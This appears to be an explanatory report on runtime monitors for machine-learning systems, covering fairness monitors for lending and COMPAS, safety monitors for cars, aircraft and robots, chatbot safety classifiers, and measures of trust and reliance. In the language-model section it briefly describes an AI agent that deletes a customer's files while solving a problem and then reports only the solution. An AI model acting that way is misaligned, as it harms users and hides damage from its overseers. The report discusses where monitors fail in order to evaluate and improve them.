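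To use the formula, the lender must know the size of every change. In the example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by exactly one point, and so raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. Knowing every change is hard outside a simulation, although Henzinger and colleagues call their technical restrictions mild. People's scores also change when they lose a job or borrow elsewhere, and the lender has no record of most of these events. The example also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group and that the monitor receives repayment results immediately, even though the lender's loans run for three years.

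In simulations that met these assumptions, the intervals followed the true values and an update took three microseconds. The researchers compared a bank that only maximised its own reward with one that also enforced equal opportunity in each decision. Over time, the gap in average credit scores became smaller under the first bank. Earlier simulations showed the same pattern. One explanation is that the second bank lends to more people in the poorer group who then default, which lowers that group's scores. A monitor that checked only equal opportunity would probably have rated the second bank as fairer.

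The second simulation modeled an agency with limited staff that looks for incidents in several places, as in pest control. The monitor estimated how much the agency's probability of discovering an incident differed between two places, and each update took 28 microseconds.

Some fairness questions cannot be answered without assumptions like these. Cano and colleagues point out that a system could refuse everybody for a million decisions and approve everybody afterwards. A monitor with data from only the refusals could not estimate the long-run approval rate. If engineers assume nothing about how the system changes, they can measure only the outcomes so far.

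### Stream-based monitoring with RTLola

The monitors above are algorithms that somebody still has to connect to a system's records. Baumeister and colleagues start with that connection. They use RTLola, a domain-specific language (a small formal language made for one kind of task) for describing monitors. An RTLola specification takes in streams, sequences of values that arrive over time, and defines new streams and alarm conditions from them.

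Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. Unlike the lender, COMPAS can have labels for both kinds of prediction, because people with either score may reoffend.

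The specification for half of equalized odds works as follows:

1. When COMPAS scores a defendant, the monitor opens a record for that person and starts counting days.
2. If the person reoffends, the monitor notes it in the record.
3. After 730 days, the monitor adds the result to the totals for the person's group and deletes the record to free memory.
4. For each group, it divides the number of reoffenders with a score above 6 by the number of all reoffenders.
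5. It raises an alarm if the highest and lowest of these rates differ by more than 0.1.

Waiting 730 days for everyone avoids the distortion the lender would get if it counted only finished loans, because early outcomes would be counted first.

RTLola's estimates don't come with intervals. To prevent false alarms at the start, the specification adds imaginary decisions to the count. If $k$ of $n$ people in a group got a certain result, the estimated rate is

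$$\frac{k+\gamma\kappa}{n+\kappa}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate the engineers expect beforehand and $\kappa$ is the number of imaginary decisions. The COMPAS test used $\gamma=0.5$ and $\kappa=100$. With these values, if the lender approved its first man and refused its first woman, the estimated gap would be 0.01 instead of 1.

The same smoothing can hide a real gap. After the lender's 1,000 applications, the estimated approval rates would be 41% for men and 36% for women, and the estimated gap would be 0.055 instead of 0.09. Even if the lender had approved only 25% of the women, the estimated gap would be exactly 0.1, which is not enough for an alarm. The imaginary decisions pull a group's estimate further towards the expected rate when the lender has less data about that group.

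Baumeister and colleagues tried the approach on simulated employers. For an employer that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor raised alarms constantly from about the 85th time step. It raised none for an employer that hired 50% of both.

They also simulated a university assigning seminar places to show how engineers might choose the settings. Each run had 100 applicants. They kept the threshold at 0.1 and compared a lottery with a method that deliberately equalises the acceptance rates of men and women. The lottery caused 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method with $\kappa=80$, but only about six times as many with $\kappa=30$. They treat a large contrast as desirable, but a lottery gives men and women the same chance, so its alarms are correct only if the requirement concerns outcomes rather than the university's policy.

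For COMPAS, the researchers replayed the real records in date order. The first final outcomes came in after two years, and the monitor detected the difference in false positive rates within a month of that. The researchers argue that the two-year wait matters little for a tool in long-term use. But the scores in the dataset date from 2013 and 2014, so the first alarm would have come in early 2015. By then every defendant in the dataset had been scored, so the alarm could have helped only later defendants.

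### FairMon

Writing such specifications is laborious even for experts. Baumeister and colleagues built FairMon, published in September 2026, to make it easier. It adds operators for conditional probabilities to RTLola, so a line of code closely resembles the formula it expresses, and it plots the results as they change. With FairMon, the COMPAS specification described above takes 13 lines instead of 30, and three computed streams instead of seven.

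The new operators account for only part of that reduction. The shorter version printed in the paper's appendix also omits the imaginary decisions and counts each reoffender at the time of the new offence instead of after 730 days. FairMon supports the smoothing, and adding it would take only two more arguments, but the two versions would not always raise an alarm at the same time.

FairMon can also read the European Union's database of content moderation decisions, the source of the Google Play figures on automated moderation. Instagram alone reports about 5.5 million decisions a day, but one specification needed fewer than 400,000 of them. Querying the database for only those records cut the loading time from almost two hours to eight minutes.

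On Google Play, the automated share was far less steady for German content than for Italian or English. The researchers suggest that the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. The counts show that treatment differed by language, but not who was worse off, because they do not include the number of wrong decisions. The appendix prints the COMPAS code where the specification for this comparison should be, so readers cannot check exactly how the monitor computed the shares.

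### An earlier monitor that needed no labels

FairCanary, the 2022 research monitor that also explains unfairness, handles missing labels in another way, by comparing the model's scores instead of its decisions. It sorts each group's scores and divides them into the same number of equal-sized bins. It then compares the average scores of matching bins, such as the top tenth of women and the top tenth of men.

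This can reveal a change before it affects any decision. If the scores of the lender's best female applicants fell from 0.95 to 0.85, they would all still be above the 0.8 cutoff and the approval gap would not change, but the gap in the top bins would. FairCanary also shows which inputs contributed to the difference, by reusing the explanations that monitoring systems already compute for individual predictions. It cannot show whether a difference in scores reflects a real difference in repayment, since that again requires labels.

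### What group comparisons miss

Fairness is better suited to automated monitoring than most human-centric requirements. Researchers broadly agree on the formulas for measuring it, though not on which one to use, and free libraries already compute them. Software can also count approvals, refusals and reoffences in microseconds, whereas a requirement such as autonomy has no obvious event to count.

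The monitor can count only by attributes in the records. The lender asks applicants for their sex and age, so its monitor can't compare outcomes by ethnicity or disability. The lender could ask for these too, but applicants would have less privacy.

Groups that combine several attributes are statistically hard to monitor. Suppose that 30 of the 300 women are over 60 and the model refuses all of them, while it approves 93 of the other 270. The gap in approval rates between men and women is still 0.09, so the monitor raises no alert. Engineers could track each combination of sex and age separately, but approval rates in small groups vary a lot by chance. If the lender's 1,000 applicants fell into ten equal groups with identical chances of approval, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 0.15. A rule like RTLola's, which compares the highest rate with the lowest,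 would give a false alarm at a threshold of 0.1. Smoothing each group's rate with 100 imaginary decisions would halve that difference, but it would also halve real differences.

Harm can also occur outside the decision the monitor counts. The lender could approve men and women equally often and still charge women more interest. Monitors can cover some such harms if somebody collects the data. In their college example, Henzinger and colleagues monitor how much money qualified students must spend, for instance on private lessons, to reach the admission cutoff. This works only because the simulation provides data on each student's spending and on who is truly qualified. The lender has no records of people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

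## How does a safety monitor work?

A safety monitor checks for signs that a system is about to cause harm. A fairness monitor needs hundreds of decisions to produce meaningful results, but a safety monitor in a car may have to judge a single camera image before the next one arrives. An email to an engineer would come too late, so the alert usually triggers an immediate response, such as braking, switching to a simpler controller or handing control to a person.

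A safety monitor must act before a collision to prevent it, so it measures proxies for harm, such as the distance to an object or the model's uncertainty. The main designs differ in which proxy they use.

### Rules on outputs

Engineers can write a rule and have the monitor check the model's output against it. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $10^2/(2\times 5)=10$ metres to stop. If the software takes a tenth of a second to react, the car covers one more metre before it starts braking. The rule might then be to brake whenever the model detects an object less than 11 metres ahead.

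The rule uses the distance to a detected object as a proxy for danger, so the car would stop for a plastic bag. It would not stop for a pedestrian the model failed to detect, because there would be no distance to compare with the threshold.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car whose model drew a box around each pedestrian in the camera image. The car stopped if a box overlapped a danger zone in front of it. Because the model could make mistakes, the researchers added a monitor that also stopped the car if the contrast of the image fell too low, as it might in fog, or if the boxes in successive images were inconsistent, for example because one suddenly appeared in front of the car.

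Rules can also draw on other sensors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor in the study checks the aircraft's position and angle, which a real aircraft could get from satellite navigation and motion sensors. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than three nautical miles from the runway or has rolled more than ten degrees to one side. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for.

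Such rules are easy to inspect, and a regulator can certify them. But they only check whether the aircraft is flying under the intended conditions. The model can still miss the runway under those conditions, or detect it correctly under others.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the examples in the model's training data. To detect such inputs, Dario and colleagues built a second monitor that measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, variation among pixels and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

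This kind of monitor uses an input's unfamiliarity as a proxy for harm. The four researchers who simulated the braking car argue against relying on that proxy in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). They tested a model that sorts small photos into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary photos, 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times the brightness. Accuracy fell as the photos became less familiar, but the model still recognised a cat in one of the brightest photos and misclassified an unaltered photo of a frog.

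Suppose this model receives 1,000 ordinary photos and 1,000 at twice the brightness, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects exactly the brightened ones:

| Photos | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened, rejected | 804 | 196 |

The detector always tells unfamiliar photos from familiar ones, but it still discards 804 of the model's correct answers and lets through 63 wrong ones, about a quarter of the model's errors.

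Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests, pairing each of 27 sets of such images with two types of neural network. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects that the model had never learned, so its answers to them were always wrong. The detector caught all of these errors but missed the model's errors on familiar images, which were typically more than 7% of the total. It missed a larger share when the researchers had instead changed the lighting, blurred the images or altered them to deceive the model.

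They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch the model's errors. That is a better test, but errors are only a proxy for harm. In their paper on evaluation, the researchers point out that mistaking a 30 speed limit sign for a 20 is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit sign.

### SafeML

SafeML, a method that Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, measures the statistical distance between a batch of recent inputs and the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

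$$D=\max_x \left|F_{\text{training}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of values at or below $x$. If 50% of the training images have a brightness below 100, but 80% of the recent images do, the distance is at least 0.3.

The monitor computes this distance for each input feature and each class the model assigns, without ground truth labels. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is somewhat larger, the monitor collects more data, and if it is very large, a person or another controller takes over.

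Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate a model's accuracy. On an artificial dataset where the class depends on a combination of two features, a simple linear classifier was right only 51% of the time in the worst of ten test rounds, but five of the six distance measures gave estimates between 76% and 99%. The estimates were much better for a more complex classifier that was almost always right, so they were least reliable where a warning mattered most. The overestimates probably occurred because SafeML compared the features one at a time, and each feature looked much the same in both classes.

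SafeML also needs enough data for a meaningful comparison. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated that it needed 91 samples to monitor a model that classified simulated driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. They added a margin and used 120, which took four seconds to collect. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 56 metres in that time, so a monitor like this is better suited to detecting a change in the weather than to detecting a child running into the road.

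With one type of classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance averaged 0.083 for data it misclassified and 0.019 for data it classified correctly. But Farhad and colleagues tested alarm thresholds by comparing batches that were about 80% correct with batches that were entirely wrong. Most real failures would probably fall between the two and be harder to detect.

A more recent version checks individual images of traffic signs for a convoy of automated vehicles. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) compute a p-value for each of an image's three colour channels, which is the probability that an image from the training distribution would be at least as far from the training data. If any of the three p-values is below 0.01, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise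 control.

Even if the p-values were perfectly calibrated, between 1% and 3% of ordinary images would fail this test. At ten images per second, that would cause a false alarm every three to ten seconds on average. The researchers also feed the result into a probabilistic model, together with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The distance matters because an odd-looking sign is more dangerous when the vehicles are already too close together.

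### Uncertain predictions

Many models give a probability for each possible answer, and a monitor can reject an answer whose probability is too low. Engineers can also run several models, or the same model several times, and measure how much the results differ. One measure of this is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a robot's model proposes ten movements for getting past a box. If all ten go left, the entropy is 0. If five go left and five go right, it is 0.69.

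Uncertainty is an imperfect proxy for danger. A neural network may be uncertain which side of the box to choose when both are safe. It can also be very confident when it is wrong, so low uncertainty does not guarantee safety.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to avoid false alarms from harmless uncertainty. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its proposed actions have high entropy. It still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that required only one of these signs. But the paper recommends the more sensitive version for robots that could injure people, because that version catches more failures and catches them sooner.

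### A second model that predicts failure

Engineers can also train a second model to recognise when the first is likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes this approach for robots. Researchers run a robot many times, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a detector on the internal values of the robot's model. During later runs, the detector gives a failure score at each step, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. "Failure" here means that the robot did not complete its task, so a run in which it completes the task but bumps into somebody still counts as a success.

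*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares several monitors of a model that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It counts a plan as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. By this definition, the model failed in 31% of the 5,119 recorded moments tested.

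Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the model's internal values | 0.50–0.53 |
| Second model, using the planner's internal values | 0.84 |
| Second model, using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path | 0.90 |
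| Second model, using all of these | 0.89 |

Unfamiliarity was almost useless here, but somewhat informative in the other task, mapping road lanes from camera images. In both tasks, the best monitor did not need access to the model's internal values, which helps anyone monitoring a model bought from another company.

The monitors were worse at predicting an outcome closer to physical harm. When Advani and colleagues tried to predict whether the planned path would pass within one metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the AUROC was only about 0.70. The monitors were better at predicting whether the plan would depart from the human's driving, but a plan can do that simply by being slower.

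The car also never drove these planned paths, because the researchers worked from recordings. *SRP* (2026) instead trains its warning models on serious failures that driving models caused while controlling a simulated car. Simulation is the obvious source of such examples, since collecting them on real roads would be dangerous.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also uses simulated failures, 50 for each monitor, and lets the user choose an acceptable rate of missed warnings. In a simplified version, the monitor gives each of 50 known failures a risk score and sets its warning threshold at the second-lowest score. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its chance of scoring below the threshold, and so being missed, is $2/51$, or about 4%. The calculation does not limit false alarms, and it may not hold for a real aircraft that fails in a way the simulation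 left out. The monitor aims to warn the pilot only a quarter of a second before the failure, which leaves little time to react.

### Judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system

The 2022 paper by Guerin and colleagues proposed evaluating a monitor by what happens to the system that contains it. Let $S$ be the system's average safety score and $M$ its average score for getting its job done:

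$$\text{safety gain}=S_{\text{with monitor}}-S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=S_{\text{with perfect model}}-S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{availability cost}=M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

The researchers applied these measures to their simulated car in 53 runs, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars.

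The monitor caught the model's errors in 18.7% of the images, missed them in 6.0% and gave false alarms in 6.5%. This looks like a good result, but its effect on the car was mixed. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs, or about eight. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the car's availability by 80%.

The 80% figure is partly due to the set-up, because after any emergency stop the car stayed stopped for the rest of the run. A false alarm near the start therefore made it miss almost the whole journey, whereas a real car could have driven on. But the accident figures don't depend on this choice in the same way, and they were also much less impressive than the results for single images.

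False alarms can even make a system less safe. In another test, a monitor rejected emergency landing spots for a drone if they seemed to contain a road or a building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when measured spot by spot, but only about a third when measured by where the drone would have landed. If the monitor rejects every good spot, the drone has to open its parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road.

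Some monitors do well on this kind of test. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes an experiment in which a monitor prevented every case where a neural network would have steered an aircraft off the runway. Researchers outside the group that proposed the measures also use them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses all three to evaluate a monitor for a car's perception.

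### How well do recent monitors perform?

Dario and colleagues used simplified versions of these measures for their runway model. They compared three monitors: the rules about flight conditions, the check for unfamiliar images, and a check on the model's internal values. The last one records the range of those values when the model detects runways correctly, then rejects images that produce values outside that range.

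The model made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table gives the results as percentages of all images. The last column shows the calculated number of errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
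| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but the model had been right on about three quarters of the images they rejected. The first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, while the monitor of internal values did nearly twice as well as chance. Judging monitors only by the errors they find slightly undervalues the rules about flight conditions, since engineers may want to reject an image taken outside those conditions even if the model is right.

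The ranking changed when the researchers damaged the images. With severe noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of them. The check for unfamiliar images rejected every image and so caught all the errors, while the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. With the mildest noise, the check for unfamiliar images still rejected almost everything, even though the model was right on 68% of the images.

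The monitors therefore complement each other, but their false alarms add up too. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems would not yet be available often enough for safety-critical use.

False alarms are also a problem for newer driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether the reasoning matches the planned path. Given nine unsafe paths and 91 safe ones, some versions flagged five or six of the unsafe paths and 28 to 44 of the safe ones, so fewer than one in five of their alarms were justified. Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate, but unsafe paths should be far rarer in ordinary driving, so an even smaller share of alarms would be justified there.

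Consistency between a model's reasoning and its path is also a proxy for safety, because the reasoning can accurately describe a dangerous manoeuvre. Some of the unsafe paths did match their accompanying reasoning.

### Why vehicles and robots dominate

Physical harm is comparatively easy to define. A simulator records the position of every car and pedestrian, so software can count collisions without asking anyone's opinion. Researchers can also replay a scene with and without a monitor to establish whether it prevented an accident. The lender from the earlier examples cannot replay a month of applications to learn how people would have felt about a different refusal letter.

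Vehicles also need automatic monitoring because people couldn't check their decisions in time. The driving models in *Drive the Thoughts* produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves about 1.4 metres between plans. Each plan covers several seconds and overlaps with the next, so not every plan needs its own check, but a monitor that took a minute would be too slow to help.

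These industries had regulators and safety engineers long before they had machine learning, and the engineers already knew how to analyse hazards, write safety rules and add components that take over when another component fails. The operational design domain came from standards for automated driving, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, later adapted it for machine learning. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance lists the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as things to monitor. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

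Dario and colleagues describe three separate lines of research on safety monitoring, which cover operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model errors, with little integration between them. Safety engineers developed the work on operating conditions, and machine learning researchers developed the work on unfamiliar inputs. A review can therefore count a system as covered for safety even if the system's monitor checks for only one of these three problems.

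### Safety in language models

For a chatbot, "safety" usually refers to the text it produces or receives, not to physical harm. Its monitor therefore checks for things like forbidden topics, rather than physical quantities like a car's braking distance.

A safety monitor is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Developers write a policy that lists forbidden content, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. They then either train the classifier on labelled examples or give the policy to a general language model and ask whether a text violates it. A general model can also check a text against several requirements at once.

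An input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. Each classifier scores the text in every category. If a score exceeds the threshold for that category, the software can block the text, replace it with a refusal or send it to a person for review.

The score measures how closely the text matches what the policy forbids, which is again a proxy for harm. A paragraph about dangerous doses of a medicine could help a nurse prevent an overdose or help someone else cause one. The policy also reflects one company's decisions about what to forbid, so even a classifier that applied it perfectly would miss any harm the company had not thought of.

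The classifier's usefulness depends on the share of harmful messages it misses and the share of harmless messages it flags. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one message in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so 91% of its alerts would be false. To make even half of the alerts correct, the developers would have to cut the share of harmless messages it flags to about 0.1%. They could miss this problem if they tested the classifier on a set in which half of the messages were harmful.

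There is little evidence of how well monitors work in real use. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The researchers find the gap especially clear for generative AI, where most of the evidence comes from gray literature and vendors' own claims. A buyer should therefore test a classifier on messages from the service where it will run.

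The measures from robotics are useful here too. Blocking a harmless answer counts as an availability cost, and sometimes it also reduces safety, as when a filter stops a person in distress from getting help. These errors may also affect some people more than others, if the classifier wrongly flags one dialect more often than another.

AI agents, which can use other software to carry out tasks, bring the two meanings of safety closer together. Naveed and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks only the final response can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. An agent might delete a customer's files while solving a problem, then politely report the solution. To catch this in time, a monitor has to check each action before the agent carries it out, much as a car's monitor checks a planned path.

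## What do monitors of trust measure?

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Confidence is a number a model produces, such as the lender's 0.9 probability that an applicant will repay. One of the three is often high when another is low. For example, a model can be confident and wrong, and a loan officer who has watched it do well for a year may still trust it.

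Reliance is also different from trust, because it is something people do. An officer who distrusts the model may still follow its advice because she has forty applications to finish by evening.

In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues give users' trust as a reason for monitoring. A monitor can help maintain trust without measuring it, for instance by catching a fall in accuracy before customers notice. Their 2024 paper cites four works as examples of trust monitoring, but all four monitor technical signals rather than anyone's attitude.

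### Four "trust" monitors

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe a monitor for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, $z_1$ to $z_\kappa$, which for ordinary images tend to lie near zero. The monitor then computes

$$\text{conf}(z)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} e^{-z_i^2/2}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

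An image with the numbers 0.5 and 1 scores 0.73, and one with 2 and 3 scores 0.04. The network's training pushes the average squared number towards 1, so an ordinary image scores around 0.6. The score roughly matched how common each kind of scene was in the training data, so the monitor measures how familiar an input is, and a score of 0.6 does not mean the system has a 60% chance of being right. Byun and Rayadurgam write that somebody still has to work out how to evaluate the monitor.

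In *A DaQL to Monitor Data Quality in Machine Learning Applications*, Ehrlinger, Haunschmid and colleagues (2019) present a tool that continuously checks the quality of a model's data in order to make predictions more accurate. They tested it in an industrial application at Siemens. At the lender, a tool like this might catch missing incomes.

In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues want a robot to decide "when learned behavior can be trusted" based on a predicted loss of performance. In the demonstration, a rover on a construction site uses one neural network to detect objects and another to predict how badly dust or rain will affect the detector. If the share of objects detected is predicted to fall by less than 5%, the rover carries on. Between 5% and 10%, it slows down and stays farther from objects, and above 10% it switches to a fail-safe procedure such as stopping.

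The fourth work, *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* by Roy, Cobb and colleagues, uses "surprise" as its signal and computes it in two layers. The first layer measures how far the model's internal values for an image, and its reasons for its answer, are from those for training images in the same class. It flags the image if either distance is larger than it is for 95% of the training images, so it would flag at least one ordinary image in twenty. The second layer checks whether the objects in a scene belong together.

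Roy and colleagues illustrate the need for context with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier movements.

They tested the second layer on images with objects in the wrong surroundings, such as a misplaced elephant. It detected them with an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.043 for the model's own confidence. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.043 means that the model was almost always more confident about the misplaced objects. Reversing the confidence scores would give 0.957, so the new layer's advantage is smaller than it looks.

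In these works, "trust" refers to whether an engineer or another piece of software should use an output. This is closest to trustworthiness but covers only a small part of it. For example, the lender's model could receive familiar, complete applications all year and still treat women unfairly. The 2025 review therefore seems right to have moved the data quality tool out of the trust category. By a strict definition, the other three don't belong there either, which would leave the 2024 paper with no examples of monitoring trust as a human-centric requirement.

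### How a composite trust score works

Some frameworks combine several requirements into one number. De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, call theirs the AI Trust Factor. It can combine five scores, each converted to a percentage:

- **Explainability.** The software looks for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. An applicant with an income of $35,000 and six years of service might need $40,000 and seven years. The fewer inputs have to change, the higher the score.
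- **Robustness.** This is the average size of those changes. A model scores badly if tiny changes reverse its decisions.
- **Fairness.** The software compares each person with the most similar person in another group. Suppose that 30 of 300 women were refused while the most similar man was approved, and 12 were approved while the most similar man was refused. The difference is 18, or 6% of the women, and the score is 94.
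- **Drift.** The software ranks the inputs by their influence on decisions and compares the ranking for recent data with the one for the training data.
- **Performance.** Engineers choose one or more metrics, such as precision, and decide how much each counts.

The Trust Factor is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$T=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Domain experts normally set the weights $w_i$. De and colleagues suggest that fairness and explainability matter more for a model that predicts disease than for one that predicts which customers will leave.

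No part of the score comes from asking or observing users. Even explainability is measured by counting inputs, on the assumption that people understand shorter explanations more easily.

A weighted sum can also hide a loss. Here are invented scores for the lender's model, with a weight of 0.2 for each part:

| Part | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 70 | 70 |
| Robustness | 60 | 72 |
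| Fairness | 90 | 70 |
| Drift | 80 | 80 |
| Performance | 75 | 85 |
| Trust Factor | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Fairness has fallen by 20 points over the quarter, yet the Trust Factor has gone up slightly. With a weight of 0.4 for fairness and 0.15 for each of the other parts, the Trust Factor would have fallen from 78.75 to 74.05, so whether the quarter counts as an improvement depends entirely on the weights.

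When the score does fall, an engineer learns little from the number. With equal weights, a fall of four points could mean fairness has lost 20 points or every part has lost four. Until the repayment results arrived, the lender would also have to leave out April's performance or use an old figure.

ComplAI has some protection against hidden losses. Before release, it compares each part with its own threshold and blocks a model that fails any of them. Its fairness score is the worst result among the groups, not the average. De and colleagues offer the Trust Factor for comparing models built for the same problem, and the alert they describe for live data depends only on the drift score. An engineer who used the Trust Factor as an alarm would lose these protections.

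### A hidden loss in real data

A more recent composite score has this problem in practice. *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) scores models on explainability, fairness, sustainability, robustness and privacy, with equal weights by default, and reports accuracy separately. The score is for choosing a model before release, but the arithmetic would be the same at runtime.

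In a comparison of six models on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, a simple neural network ranked first overall with the second-lowest fairness score. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the best fairness score but ranked fourth overall.

| | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.742 | 0.709 |
| Fairness score | 0.886 | 0.947 |
| Robustness score | 0.693 | 0.531 |
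| Gap between men and women in favourable predictions | 0.148 | 0.069 |

The neural network's gap would set off the lender's fairness monitor, which has a threshold of 0.1, while XGBoost's would not. With so few applicants, part of the difference may be chance. The difference in fairness is barely visible in the overall score, because the neural network's lead in robustness more than offsets its lower fairness.

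The fairness score also understates the gap because it averages six differences between men and women. The neural network was almost equally accurate for both sexes, which improves its average. Nguyen and colleagues let users change the weights, but fairness would need nearly half the total weight before XGBoost overtook the neural network.

### Measuring reliance instead

Researchers who study how people work with AI have moved closer to what "trust" suggests by measuring what people do with advice. In a common experiment, a person makes a decision, receives the AI's advice and then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

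| | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong, advice right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough to measure this. Suppose the lender sends each of two loan officers 100 borderline applications with the model's advice, which is right for 80 of them. One officer accepts the 80 right recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Her colleague accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have accepted 80 recommendations, but she has decided every case correctly and he has decided only 68 correctly, fewer than the 80 he would have got right by always following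 the model.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that people can rely on AI more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that assessed photos and specifications. Some participants received only the AI's combined advice, while others could also compare its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. Some also received written explanations.

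Participants who could compare the two assessments followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, whether or not the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, the comparison did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate better advice. Since the AI was usually right, following it more often can raise a person's accuracy even if that person cannot tell good advice from bad.

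*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from two AIs, found a similar effect. The AIs misled initially correct teams in only 1.7% of cases, but this rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

The 1.7% is a share of all cases in which teams were right at first, which can include cases where the AIs were right too. If those cases are included, the share would be higher among only the cases where the advice was wrong. Anyone who sets a threshold for over-reliance would have to specify which cases count.

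### Could a deployed monitor measure reliance?

A monitor would need the officer's first decision, the model's advice, the final decision and the right answer. The lender's software already has the advice and can easily store the final decision, but the officer's first decision and the right answer are harder to get.

Officers could record a decision before they see the advice, but this takes time and may change how they use the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method for data without these initial decisions, which compares people who received advice with a control group that did not. To use it, the lender could withhold the advice for a random tenth of applications. This would show how the advice changes decisions on average, but not whether it changed any particular decision.

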